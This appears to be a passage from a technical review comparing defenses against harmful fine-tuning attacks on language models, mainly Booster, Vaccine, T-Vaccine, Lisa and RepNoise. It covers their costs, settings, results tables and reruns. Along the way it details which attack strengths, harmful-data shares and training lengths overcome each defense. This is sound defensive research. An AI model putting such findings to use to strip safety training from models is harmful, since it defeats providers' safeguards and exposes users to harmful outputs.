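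TAR simulates attacks of 64 steps, and the comparison limits it to 250 outer updates so that its training budget is similar to the other methods'. The time given for TAR is therefore not that of an unrestricted run. Training Llama3-8B with TAR always ran out of memory, so the researchers tested the checkpoint that TAR's developers had released. PATCHER simulates 300 attack steps but needs less computation than Booster because it reuses each simulated attack for 1,000 updates. Over the whole run, PATCHER takes 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 updates with two passes each, for a total of 34,500 passes. Booster makes 45,000 passes for the same number of updates.

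### Is a one-time cost better than a cost per request?

Huang and colleagues justify Booster's overhead on the grounds that it is incurred only once, whereas a defense such as Lisa adds overhead to every fine-tuning request. In their own measurements, however, Lisa increased only memory use, from 40.01 to 45.35 GB, and fine-tuning took 0.10 hours with or without it. Nguyen and colleagues also found that Lisa increased memory use, from 40.10 to 53.87 GB, but not time, which was 0.26 hours in both cases.

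Huang and colleagues round to a hundredth of an hour, so Lisa could still add as much as 36 seconds to each job. Booster adds 1.32 hours to alignment, so even at 36 seconds per job, Lisa's added time would take 132 jobs to match Booster's, and it would never match it if Lisa adds no time.

Lisa spends some of the training steps on refusals instead of the user's task. If the total number of steps stays the same, this reduces accuracy on the user's task but doesn't add training time. *Q-realign* (2026), however, counts Lisa as adding time. It introduces a defense that repairs a model's safety while compressing its weights to lower precision, and reports that this defense adds 1.4 GPU hours on a 7B model, 0.8 fewer than Lisa. That puts Lisa at 2.2 extra hours. On that figure, the first customer would be enough to offset Booster's extra training time, although the two experiments aren't directly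 comparable.

The one-time argument works better against defenses that do more computation on every job. Antibody's own fine-tuning stage adds 0.20 hours per job in the measurements of Nguyen and colleagues. Booster's extra 4.09 hours of alignment equals the added time of about 20 such jobs. (Antibody also includes a costly alignment stage, so it pays in both places.)

*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a defense that works only during fine-tuning, and criticizes Booster's three gradients per step as a significant overhead. The criticism is fair when there is only one customer. In the standard test bed, Booster needs 30,000 gradient computations for alignment and 2,000 for fine-tuning, while the SFT baseline needs 12,000 in total. But alignment is done only once, so with a thousand customers the totals are 2.03 million for Booster and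 2.01 million for SFT, a difference of 1%.

Memory may matter more than time to a provider running many jobs. A 48 GB graphics card can run an ordinary fine-tuning job, which uses 40.10 GB, but not a Lisa job, which uses 53.87 GB. Booster needs extra memory only during alignment, so the provider can still use a 48 GB card for customers' jobs. On balance, Huang and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable for a large service, but the saving they can demonstrate over Lisa is in memory.

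The description "one-time" also leaves out the search for settings. The PATCHER comparison tried four values of α and four of λ for Booster. Sixteen full alignment runs at 3.32 hours each would take 53 hours, and the researchers would also have to attack each resulting model to see which settings worked. The provider has to repeat at least some of this work for each new base model.

### How strong and how long the simulated attack should be

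Huang and colleagues varied λ and α separately, then ran the standard attack with SST2 as the user's task. The table orders the results of both experiments by the product λα, the approximate strength of the penalty.

| λ | α | λα | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 31.8 | 93.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 25.6 | 93.35 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.7 | 92.78 |
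| 5 | 0.1 (default) | 0.5 | 8.3 | 93.23 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 5.2 | 93.46 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 72.4 | 92.66 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 23.4 | 93.58 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 78.0 | 89.11 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 77.2 | 93.58 |

Booster is fairly robust to changes in λ. Raising it from 5 to 20 does no harm, and even at 50 the harmful score stays below that of the undefended model. At 100 the defense fails. Huang and colleagues suggest that a penalty this large prevents the model from learning the refusals properly. This fits the bowl example, where a heavy penalty moves the weights toward compliance.

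The harmful score is more sensitive to the step size, α. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the score from 8.3 to 72.4. The overall strength of the penalty, λα, can't fully explain this increase, because λ = 50 with α = 0.1 has twice the product of the α = 0.5 setting but a score of only 23.4. Another setting with the same product of 5 but a longer step scores 78.0.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the failure: training may become unstable, and a step that is too long no longer resembles a real harmful update. The instability might arise because, in the Taylor expansion, making α five times larger multiplies the slope term by five but the curvature term by 25. The model can then more easily lower the penalty by making the simulated attack overshoot rather than by reducing the slope. The error from the omitted second-order term also grows 25-fold.

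The long step doesn't fail because it goes further than the attack it is supposed to imitate. By the earlier rough estimate, an attacker's step in the test bed is at most 0.04 long, so α = 0.5 covers about a dozen of the attack's 2,000 steps. A real attacker recomputes the gradient after each small step, whereas Booster moves in a single straight line, so a provider can't prepare for a longer attack simply by increasing α.

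Booster can be much worse than no defense when its settings are wrong. The undefended model scores 31.8, and three of the settings in the table give scores above 70. Fine-tuning accuracy is of little use for detecting this. With λ = 100 it is 93.58%, slightly higher than at the defaults, so a provider has to attack its own model to discover the problem. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a poor choice of step size can make Booster fail or destabilize its training, and raises the same concern about the size of Vaccine's perturbation.

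Akram and colleagues use a default λ of 0.001, which is 5,000 times smaller than Booster's. This penalty probably had very little effect, since even λ = 0.1 only reduced the harmful score from 31.8 to 25.6 in Huang and colleagues' tests. When Akram and colleagues varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, the model refused 30% or 40% of harmful prompts after the attack, with no clear trend. They tested only ten prompts, so the difference is one answer, and two runs with identical settings differed by two answers. These experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about the best value of λ.

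Nguyen and colleagues let λ change during training instead. At each step they compute the smallest change to the alignment update that still reduces the penalty by a required amount. With the target they chose, their formula simplifies to

λ = max(0, 5 − (s · a)/‖s‖²)

where a is the gradient of the alignment loss and s is the gradient of the penalty. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, learning to refuse already lowers the penalty and λ falls below 5. If they conflict, λ rises above 5. On AGNEWS, replacing Booster's constant λ with this rule cut the harmful score from 15.9 to 9.0, at a small cost in fine-tuning accuracy. The rule still requires someone to choose the target, and it leaves α fixed at 0.1.

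### How many harmful examples the provider needs

Booster needs compliant answers to harmful prompts, which a provider may be reluctant to collect in large numbers. Huang and colleagues found that a few dozen can be enough:

| Harmful examples used in alignment | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score after the attack | 65.9 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

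Results change abruptly between 20 and 50 examples, and below that change the model again does worse than one with no defense. One possible reason is memorization. In 10,000 updates with batches of ten, the algorithm processes each of 20 examples about 5,000 times. The model could satisfy the penalty by becoming insensitive to those particular answers, or by partly learning them, without becoming resistant to others.

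The differences among the larger sets are too small to interpret. The test with 5,000 examples scored 4.0, but it should use the default setup, which scored 8.3 in the paper's other tests. That difference of about four points is larger than the gap between the scores for 100 and 500 examples. The small differences between good values of λ and α are uncertain for the same reason.

Booster did worse with fewer refusals. With 500 instead of 5,000, its harmful score after the standard attack was 26.6. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the refusals and the harmful examples together, and averaged the results over three tasks with 20% harmful data. The harmful score was 13.1 with 4,972 examples of each kind, 25.0 with 2,500 and 39.3 with 1,000. If the number of epochs stays the same, fewer refusals also mean fewer updates, so these tests can't separate the effect of too little data from that of too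 little training. They do show that 1,000 harmful examples aren't enough on their own.

Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that earlier work used overlapping data for alignment, attack and evaluation, so they built three separate sets. The test with 50 harmful examples would be worth repeating on their data, because overlap could make a small set look more representative than it is.

### One setting for every customer

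Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best λ and α differ between downstream tasks. A provider can't tune them for each customer, so it needs a compromise that works for every task, and Huang and colleagues describe finding one as challenging. They use the same settings throughout their own comparison across tasks, so those results don't depend on tuning for each task.

The settings also depend on the model and on how many of its weights the provider trains. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* searched α from 0.01 to 0.1 and λ from 5 to 30, and selected α = 0.02 and λ = 10. This step size α is a fifth of Booster's default, and the penalty weight λ is twice the default. According to the paper, Booster, Vaccine and TAR all need careful retuning for different model sizes to keep the loss stable.

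One reason is that α sets the length of the whole step, regardless of how many weights are trained. In the test bed's LoRA setup, a step of length 0.1 covers two or three of the attacker's steps at their maximum length. An attacker who trains all 1.5 billion weights with AdamW at the same learning rate, 0.00001, can move about 0.39 in one step. The selected α of 0.02 is about one-twentieth of that. To cover two or three such steps, α would have to be about 1, which is ten times the largest value in the search and the value at which Booster failed on Llama-2-7B.

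## Results under the standard attack

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with each defense and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples. Between 0% and 20% of these were harmful, and the rest came from SST2. The harmful scores afterwards were:

| Harmful share | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 | 33.58 |
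| RepNoise | 1.2 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 55.5 | 31.02 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 | 28.20 |
| Lisa | 0.9 | 14.5 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 39.1 | 21.88 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 | 10.94 |

Booster had the lowest score at every share of harmful data above zero. In the default attack, with 100 harmful examples, it gave 83 unsafe answers to the 1,000 test prompts, while the SFT baseline gave 337. With no harmful data, Booster had the highest score of the five methods, but the highest and lowest scores differed by only ten answers.

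Huang and colleagues write that Booster lowers the average harmful score by up to 17.26% compared with Vaccine and 20.08% compared with RepNoise. These figures are percentage-point differences between the averages in the table. The relative reductions are 61% and 65%.

Booster's advantage shrinks as the attack gets stronger. It cuts the SFT baseline's harmful score by 78% when 5% of the data is harmful, but by 59% when 20% is. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful score rises with the harmful share, which they call a common weakness of alignment-stage defenses. The shrinking advantage also fits the idea that the penalty works by reducing harmful gradients, because a larger harmful share leaves fewer benign examples to outweigh those gradients.

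### Results by task

Huang and colleagues also compared four tasks at what they describe as the default harmful share of 10%. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the fine-tuning accuracy:

| Method | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 33.7 / 93.1 | 30.7 / 85.9 | 14.8 / 15.2 | 40.7 / 45.7 | 30.0 / 60.0 |
| RepNoise | 32.1 / 93.0 | 27.3 / 85.5 | 16.6 / 16.1 | 36.5 / 41.8 | 28.1 / 59.1 |
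| Vaccine | 28.3 / 93.7 | 25.2 / 86.1 | 3.7 / 15.3 | 43.4 / 44.7 | 25.2 / 60.0 |
| Lisa | 23.7 / 92.3 | 16.8 / 83.2 | 5.1 / 12.0 | 14.3 / 41.4 | 15.0 / 57.2 |
| Booster | 8.3 / 93.2 | 7.1 / 87.2 | 6.4 / 17.1 | 36.7 / 45.2 | 14.6 / 60.7 |

Booster works well on the two classification tasks but barely helps on AlpacaEval, where it scores 36.7 and SFT scores 40.7. This failure is important because AlpacaEval is the task most like ordinary chatbot use.

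One possible reason is that the attack is longer. The AlpacaEval run uses 700 examples for 100 epochs, so it takes 7,000 steps instead of 2,000, and the model sees each harmful example 100 times instead of 20. Another possible reason is the user's data. AlpacaEval's answers are long, helpful responses to varied requests, and Qi and colleagues found that training on this kind of data weakens refusals even without harmful examples. Booster's penalty only concerns steps on harmful data, so it may not prevent this. The experiment changes both the task and the training length, so it can't show which matters more.

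The GSM8K column seems to come from a weaker attack than the rest of the table. An appendix table gives GSM8K results at several shares of harmful data, and the column's scores for SFT (14.8) and RepNoise (16.6) match the appendix scores at 5%, as do their accuracies. At 10%, SFT's appendix score is 23.2. Booster's 6.4 matches neither its appendix score at 5% (7.7) nor the one at 10% (9.5). If the appendix scores at 10% replace the GSM8K column, the four-task averages become 15.4 for Booster, 16.2 for Lisa and 32.1 for SFT, and the ranking stays the same.

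Setting either λ or α to zero turns Booster into the SFT baseline, so the paper also contains three different scores for what should be the same model under the same attack: 33.7 in the main comparison, 31.8 in the test of α and 27.0 in the test of λ. Huang and colleagues give one number per setting with no range, so differences of a few points may well be due to chance. Booster's score of 8.3 is much too far below even the lowest SFT score for chance to explain the gap.

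The paper's prose also doesn't match its tables in two places. It reports that Booster's average harmful score across the four tasks is 19.68 points lower than RepNoise's and 16.7 points lower than Vaccine's, but the averages in the table differ by 13.5 and 10.5 points. It also reports an accuracy gain of 0.71 points over SFT across three models, but the table shows a gain of 0.04.

### Accuracy and general ability

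Booster's safety doesn't seem to come from blocking learning. Its SST2 accuracy averages 93.03% across the five shares of harmful data tested, compared with 90.39% for SFT. Most of that difference comes from the run with no harmful data, in which Booster reaches 92.89% and SFT only 81.54%. Across the other four shares, Booster averages 93.06% and SFT 92.60%.

Huang and colleagues conjecture that ordinary alignment overfits, making the model refuse harmless requests too, and that the penalty prevents this by giving training a second objective. The SFT baseline's results fit the first part of this explanation. Its accuracy jumps to 91.74% once 5% of the user's data is harmful, and training on compliant answers to harmful prompts would counteract a tendency to refuse everything.

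SST2 is an easy test of whether a model can still learn. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* reports that Llama-2-7B scores 0% on it before fine-tuning, largely because the model doesn't answer in the required format. Much of the improvement after fine-tuning therefore probably comes from learning to reply with a single word. GSM8K is harder, and the model scores 2.7% on it before fine-tuning. In the appendix experiments with 5% to 20% harmful data, Booster averages 18.05% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 15.55% for the SFT baseline.

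Huang and colleagues also tested whether alignment had damaged the model's general ability before any user fine-tuned it. They gave GSM8K problems to aligned versions of Google's Gemma2-9B. The Booster version solved 13.4%, the SFT version 13.8%, the RepNoise version 12.8% and the Vaccine version 9.5%. They concluded that Booster doesn't significantly hurt general reasoning.

This evidence is weak because it comes from one mathematics test. The baseline is also strangely low, given that the SFT version of the same model scored 59.5% after fine-tuning on a GSM8K dataset that was 10% harmful. Either ordinary alignment had already suppressed most of the model's mathematical ability, or the model wasn't giving its answers in the expected form. The results show that Booster does about as little extra damage as any method here, but not that the aligned model is a good general assistant.

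### A rerun with new data

Nguyen and colleagues reran Booster as a baseline for Antibody on their non-overlapping data, with attack examples from a larger release of BeaverTails. Their default harmful share was 20%, twice the original default. They used a batch size of 16 for most models, which shortened the usual attack to about 1,260 steps, and measured the harmful score on 699 prompts. They averaged results over three random seeds, except on AlpacaEval, which they ran once to save money.

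On Llama-2-7B, Booster's harmful score averages 19.04 over the four tasks, compared with 33.57 for SFT. Booster scores 14.3 on SST2 (SFT 36.3), 15.9 on AGNEWS (SFT 34.6) and 9.1 on GSM8K (SFT 23.9). It fails again on AlpacaEval, scoring 36.9 compared with 39.5 for SFT.

The average of 19.04 looks worse than the original 14.63, but the attack contains twice as much harmful data. A fairer comparison is the part of the SFT baseline's harmful score that Booster removes at each harmful share. All three series use Llama-2-7B:

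| Harmful share | SST2, original | GSM8K, original appendix | GSM8K, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78% | 48% | 84% |
| 10% | 75% | 59% | 81% |
| 15% | 71% | 65% | 73% |
| 20% | 59% | 57% | 62% |
| 25% | – | – | 52% |

At a 20% share, Booster reduces the harmful score by about 60% in all three series. The SST2 rerun gives 61%, which is close agreement given that it used new data and a different batch size. The protection weakens steadily in two of the series but not in the original GSM8K results, perhaps because single runs are noisy.

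*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) tested Booster on a newer model, Qwen-3.5-4B, with a much higher share of harmful data. When half the user's data was harmful, Booster's harmful score averaged 0.67 on AGNEWS and 0.72 on GSM8K, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The rerun disagrees with the original about Gemma. In this table, the first number in each pair is the SFT baseline's harmful score and the second is Booster's:

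| Model and task | Original, 10% harmful | Rerun, 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SST2 | 33.7 → 8.3 | 36.3 → 14.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 23.2 → 9.5 | 23.9 → 9.1 |
| Gemma2-9B, SST2 | 64.3 → 11.2 | 40.8 → 28.5 |
| Gemma2-9B, GSM8K | 26.4 → 2.3 | 32.1 → 22.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, SST2 | 25.5 → 1.6 | 33.9 → 4.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | 37.9 → 4.9 | 14.5 → 2.2 |

Booster does very well on Qwen2-7B in both papers. On Gemma2-9B it removed 83% and 91% of the harmful score in the original but only 30% and 31% in the rerun. The rerun's larger harmful share probably explains some of this drop, but the larger share made much less difference on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B. Booster's settings may also explain the drop, because the method is sensitive to them and researchers testing a rival method have less reason to retune it for each model. Nguyen and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

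*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives identical figures for Booster on all three models, so it should not count as a second replication.

### Lisa, and Booster with Lisa

Lisa, which mixes refusals into the user's training run, is Booster's closest competitor in these tests. Booster is clearly better on SST2 and AGNEWS with Llama-2-7B, and Lisa is far better on AlpacaEval. They are close on GSM8K. In the original appendix, Lisa averages 10.38 and Booster 11.48 over harmful shares from 5% to 20%. In the rerun, Booster scores lower at 5% and 10%, and Lisa scores lower from 15% upwards. Because of AlpacaEval, Lisa has the better four-task average in the rerun, at 15.29 compared with Booster's 19.04.

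Lisa's disadvantage is accuracy. On GSM8K in the original appendix, it averages 12.00%, about 6 points below Booster and 3.6 below the SFT baseline.

A provider can use both, since they act at different stages. Huang and colleagues tried both together on GSM8K:

| Harmful share | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Average | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | 4.9 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 10.38 | 12.00 |
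| Booster | 7.7 | 9.5 | 11.4 | 17.3 | 11.48 | 18.05 |
| Booster + Lisa | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.88 | 13.83 |

Combining Booster with Lisa keeps the harmful score near 2 at every harmful share, avoiding the weakening that affects each method alone. This is probably because Booster makes the harmful loss flat only near the aligned weights, and Lisa keeps the weights from moving far. On Llama-2-7B, the combination is about 4 points less accurate than Booster alone. On the stronger models, it loses little or no accuracy. At a 10% harmful share, it reached 61.1% on Gemma2-9B and 69.1% on Qwen2-7B, compared with 58.4% and 70.0% for Booster alone.

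This result holds up well in the rerun by Nguyen and colleagues. With 20% harmful data, combining Booster and Lisa gave average harmful scores of 1.84 on Llama-2-7B, 1.67 on Qwen2-7B and 2.72 on Gemma2-9B across SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K. On Gemma2-9B, Booster alone averaged 23.27 and Lisa alone 27.01. Neither paper tests the combination on AlpacaEval, the task on which Booster is weakest.

### Does the penalty slow the fall in harmful loss?

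Huang and colleagues tracked the harmful loss of both models during an attack with 10% harmful data, because a low harmful score doesn't prove that the penalty works in the intended way. The SFT model's harmful loss started high and fell steeply. Booster's started much lower but fell so slowly that after 2,000 steps it was well above the SFT model's. The pattern was much the same for harmful examples outside the training data.

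So the loss does fall more slowly, as intended. But the two models start from such different points that the comparison is hard to interpret. The gap in harmful loss opens during the first 4,000 steps of alignment:

| Alignment step | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 1.582 | 2.287 | 3.017 | 4.227 | 4.415 | 4.191 | 3.920 |
| Booster | 1.582 | 1.572 | 1.582 | 1.638 | 1.770 | 1.699 | 1.736 |

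These losses must be averages per token, because the total for a paragraph-long answer would be in the hundreds. A loss of 1.582 corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for each correct token. Ordinary alignment reduces that probability to 2%, while Booster reduces it only to 18%.

Huang and colleagues' conjecture, that the penalty changes how learning to refuse affects the harmful loss, doesn't say why the loss should stay low rather than high. The gradient-norm reading of the penalty supplies a reason. In their paper on model immunization, Nguyen and colleagues prove two bounds on the gradient of a loss whose curvature always lies between two positive values, σ_min and σ_max. Applied to the harmful loss h, with lowest possible value h*, they give

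2σ_min · (h − h*) ≤ ‖∇h‖² ≤ 2σ_max · (h − h*)

The right-hand bound implies that the gradient must be small when the harmful loss is low. If h* is near zero and σ_max is the same for both models, the drop in harmful loss from 3.920 to 1.736 lowers the maximum possible gradient by about a third. A low harmful loss therefore helps keep the penalty small, as in the bowl example.

The left-hand bound is more worrying, because it means that a small gradient requires a loss near the minimum, where the model complies. But it holds only for bowl-shaped losses, and a language model's loss isn't bowl-shaped. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a small harmful gradient doesn't imply that a model is close to the harmful optimum. The aligned models' harmful scores before any attack support this argument. The Booster version of Gemma2-9B scored 0.7, compared with 1.5 for the SFT version.

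The small rise in Booster's harmful loss during alignment could explain such reliable refusals if it falls on the first few words of compliant answers. A rise of 0.154 per token adds up to about 31 over a 200-token answer, enough to give each of the first three tokens a probability of roughly 1 in 30,000 and leave the rest unchanged. Huang and colleagues don't break the loss down by token, so this is only a possibility. Researchers could test it by supplying the first words of a compliant answer and seeing whether the model continues it.

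Booster's harmful loss may fall slowly simply because it starts low. Ordinary alignment raises the harmful loss by more than 2, and an attack can quickly reverse that increase. Booster hardly raises it, so there is less to reverse. This can't be the whole explanation, because Booster's harmful loss ends higher than the SFT model's, and its harmful score stays far lower. Measuring how much the penalty itself contributes would require comparing models that start with the same harmful loss.

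## How it differs from perturbing embeddings

Largely the same researchers published *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) seven months before Booster. This defense simulates damage by disturbing the model's activations instead of its weights. Activations, which the papers call hidden embeddings, are the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. Vaccine shifts them in the direction that hurts refusals most and trains the model to refuse anyway.

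### Harmful embedding drift

Vaccine began with an experiment in which Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, then fine-tuned it on SST2 mixed with different shares of harmful data. They ran the alignment examples through the model before and after this second stage and measured the distance between the two sets of activations at the output of each attention layer (the part of a transformer block that combines information from different tokens). This distance, which they called "harmful embedding drift", grew with the share of harmful data.

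A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, the layer's output changes from Wx to Wx + ΔWx, and the extra term ΔWx is the drift. Booster simulates the change in the weights, while Vaccine simulates the resulting drift in the activations.

The claim that drift breaks alignment is less secure. In one attack, drift began to climb at about step 1,000 and the alignment loss began to rise at about step 1,500. This order fits the claim, but the same weight updates produce both changes, so the timing can't show that one causes the other. Huang and colleagues call drift "a probable cause" in the abstract and "the fundamental reason" in the introduction. The weaker wording is better, as it is for Booster's "harmful perturbation".

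### The worst-case shift

Vaccine looks for weights that keep the alignment loss low under the most damaging shift of limited size:

minimize over w: the maximum, over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of f_ε(w)

Here ε is a list of shifts (ε₁, …, ε_L), one for each of the L layers, and f_ε(w) is the alignment loss when the algorithm adds those shifts to the layers' outputs. The number ρ limits the norm of the whole list.

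Finding the true maximum would be expensive, so Vaccine approximates the loss as a straight line in ε. The worst shift then points along the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to the activations, which is written ∇ₑf when all layers are taken together. Each training update has four steps:

1. Run a batch of refusals through the model and back, to get the gradient gₗ of the alignment loss with respect to each layer's activations.
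2. Set each layer's shift to εₗ = ρ · gₗ/‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖.
3. Run the same batch again with the shifts added, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights with that gradient and discard the shifts.

Each layer's gradient is divided by the length of all the gradients taken as one vector, so a layer with a larger gradient gets a larger shift. Suppose a model's two layers have gradients of length 0.3 and 0.4, which gives a combined length of 0.5. With ρ = 5, the shifts have lengths 3 and 4, and the straight-line approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5.

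The direction of the perturbation matters. Huang and colleagues also tried adding random noise. At one noise level, the harmful score after the attack was 56.0 and accuracy on SST2 fell to 73.8%. Gradient-based shifts with ρ = 2 gave a harmful score of 49.0 and accuracy of 93.6%. Much stronger noise cut the harmful score to 16.6, but accuracy was then 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing between two labels.

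Larger shifts gave lower harmful scores and, eventually, lower accuracy:

| ρ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score after the attack | 54.4 | 56.8 | 54.4 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 44.2 |
| Fine-tuning accuracy | 94.4 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 89.0 |
| Alignment loss after the attack | 0.0437 | 0.0300 | 0.0075 | 0.0065 | 0.0071 | 0.0089 |

The bottom row shows the alignment loss after the attack, which Vaccine is designed to keep low. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 1 reduced this loss by almost a factor of six, but the harmful score stayed at 54.4. The loss is measured on the provider's alignment examples and the harmful score on new prompts, so a model can keep reproducing the safe answers it was trained on and still answer other harmful requests.

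These scores are high partly because the initial alignment was poor. The Vaccine model had a harmful score of 43.8 before any user fine-tuned it. With no harmful data in the user's file, Vaccine scored 42.4 and the SFT baseline 48.6, a gap of 6.2 points. The gap was 9.8 points when 5% of the data was harmful, 7.0 at 10% and 3.4 at 20%. Most of Vaccine's average advantage was therefore present without an attack, so this experiment is weak evidence that Vaccine resists one. Later papers used a different set of refusals, which gives the SFT baseline a starting harmful score near 1, so their tests of Vaccine are more informative.

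### T-Vaccine perturbs only some layers

In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether every layer needs to be perturbed by varying how many of Llama-2-7B's layers they perturbed, starting from the first. The harmful score after the attack was 14.6 with about 20 layers perturbed, compared with 23.8 with all 32. The last ten layers had smaller gradients on harmful examples than the first 20, which suggested that gradient size could be used to choose layers without trying every combination.

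T-Vaccine measures the size of the harmful loss's gradient with respect to each layer's activations at regular intervals during alignment. At each update it samples a few layers (eight by default), with a layer's probability of being picked proportional to its gradient size. It perturbs and trains only those layers and freezes the rest, which saves enough memory for a 7B model to fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB.

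The comparison below uses SST2 as the user's task, with 2,000 refusals for alignment. The figures are harmful scores:

| Harmful share | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 1.0 | 14.4 | 30.9 | 71.9 | 79.2 |
| RepNoise | 1.8 | 13.0 | 26.6 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Vaccine | 1.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 | 45.7 | 59.9 |
| TAR | 0.4 | 11.4 | 19.2 | 35.7 | 53.7 |
| T-Vaccine | 0.8 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 30.3 | 48.3 |

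Here Vaccine started at about the same level as the baseline and clearly slowed the damage, and T-Vaccine did better at every share of harmful data. T-Vaccine's improvement over Vaccine was larger on GSM8K, where the harmful score fell from 34.3 to 18.0. Both methods lowered accuracy on SST2 by two or three points. Liu and colleagues did not test Booster.

They attribute the gain to sparing "safety-irrelevant" layers, but T-Vaccine also trains only eight layers at a time, which may itself affect how the model learns to refuse, and it perturbs each of those layers more strongly. ρ limits the combined size of the shifts across all perturbed layers, so if the layers have similar gradients, each one shifts twice as far when eight are perturbed as when 32 are. The number of layers matters less than the first experiment suggests, since drawing 17 at a time gave a harmful score of 14.2, about the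 same as drawing eight, though drawing five gave 20.4.

### Activations or weights

The table compares the two kinds of perturbation:

| | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm disturbs | Activations | Weights |
| Direction | Raises the alignment loss fastest | Lowers the harmful loss fastest |
| Data | Refusals only | Refusals and compliant answers |
| What it tries to secure | Refusals stay likely | Compliance is slow to learn |
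| Size limit | ρ | α |

A first-order approximation shows the relationship more exactly. The worst shift raises the alignment loss by about ρ times the length of its gradient, so the two objectives are roughly

Vaccine: f(w) + ρ · ‖∇ₑf‖

Booster: f(w) + λα · ‖∇h(w)‖

Both methods penalize the size of a gradient. Vaccine penalizes the gradient of the alignment loss, which training already minimizes. As the model assigns higher probability to refusals, this loss and its gradient usually shrink together. Booster penalizes the gradient of the harmful loss, and one way to shrink that gradient is to make compliant answers more likely. Vaccine therefore doesn't share Booster's failure, in which a heavy penalty pushes the model toward compliance. Vaccine's typical failure is milder, in that as ρ rises, the model retains its alignment training so strongly that it learns the user's task less well.

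Booster's simulated step matches an attack more closely than Vaccine's shifts do. It follows the gradient of the harmful loss, as an attacker would, at least at the start. Vaccine shifts embeddings to simulate the drift that harmful training causes on refusals. That drift is a side effect of lowering the harmful loss, and it may not point in the same direction as Vaccine's shifts.

Vaccine simulates the damage, so the cause shouldn't matter. Benign data can also move activations and weaken refusals, but Booster's penalty covers only steps on harmful data. If this were a large advantage for Vaccine, it should do well on AlpacaEval, where Booster barely helps. The results conflict. Vaccine cut the harmful score on AlpacaEval from 67.8 to 54.0 in its own paper, but it did slightly worse than the SFT baseline in Booster's main comparison.

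Shifts in activations are also less constrained than changes in weights. Vaccine computes new shifts for every batch, so they can fit the examples in that batch, whereas an attacker has to find one set of weights that works for all prompts. Vaccine may therefore train against some shifts that no fine-tuning run would produce, which uses effort that could go into more realistic threats.

The most practical difference is the data each method needs. Unlike Booster, Vaccine does not require a provider to collect or write compliant answers to harmful prompts. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues argue that refusals alone may not contain enough information to counter the attack. T-Vaccine uses 200 harmful examples, but only to decide which layers to perturb, and never trains the weights on them.

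The methods leave different gaps. Vaccine does nothing directly to slow the learning of compliant answers, and it protects refusals only against shifts up to about ρ, on prompts like those in the alignment data. Booster makes harmful learning slow near the aligned weights, but doesn't directly protect refusals from other kinds of training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, put the two in separate groups, one for robustness to bounded perturbations and one for simulated attacks. They argue that both have the same underlying weakness: each defense prepares for a limited attacker, and nothing enforces the protection once the attacker goes further. (Vaccine does lose much of its effect in long attacks on open weights.)

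Both approaches also build on supervised fine-tuning, but commercial models usually get further safety training based on human or automated preferences. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists this mismatch as an open problem for Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster.

### RepNoise removes information instead

A third approach tries to remove information that an attacker could use in fine-tuning. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that safety training hides harmful abilities without removing them, which would explain why a few examples bring them back. Their method, RepNoise, combines three aims in one loss. It keeps the loss on harmless text low, raises the loss on harmful answers, and pushes the activations on harmful text toward random Gaussian noise at every layer. If those activations were pure noise, later layers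 could not recover the text's content from them.

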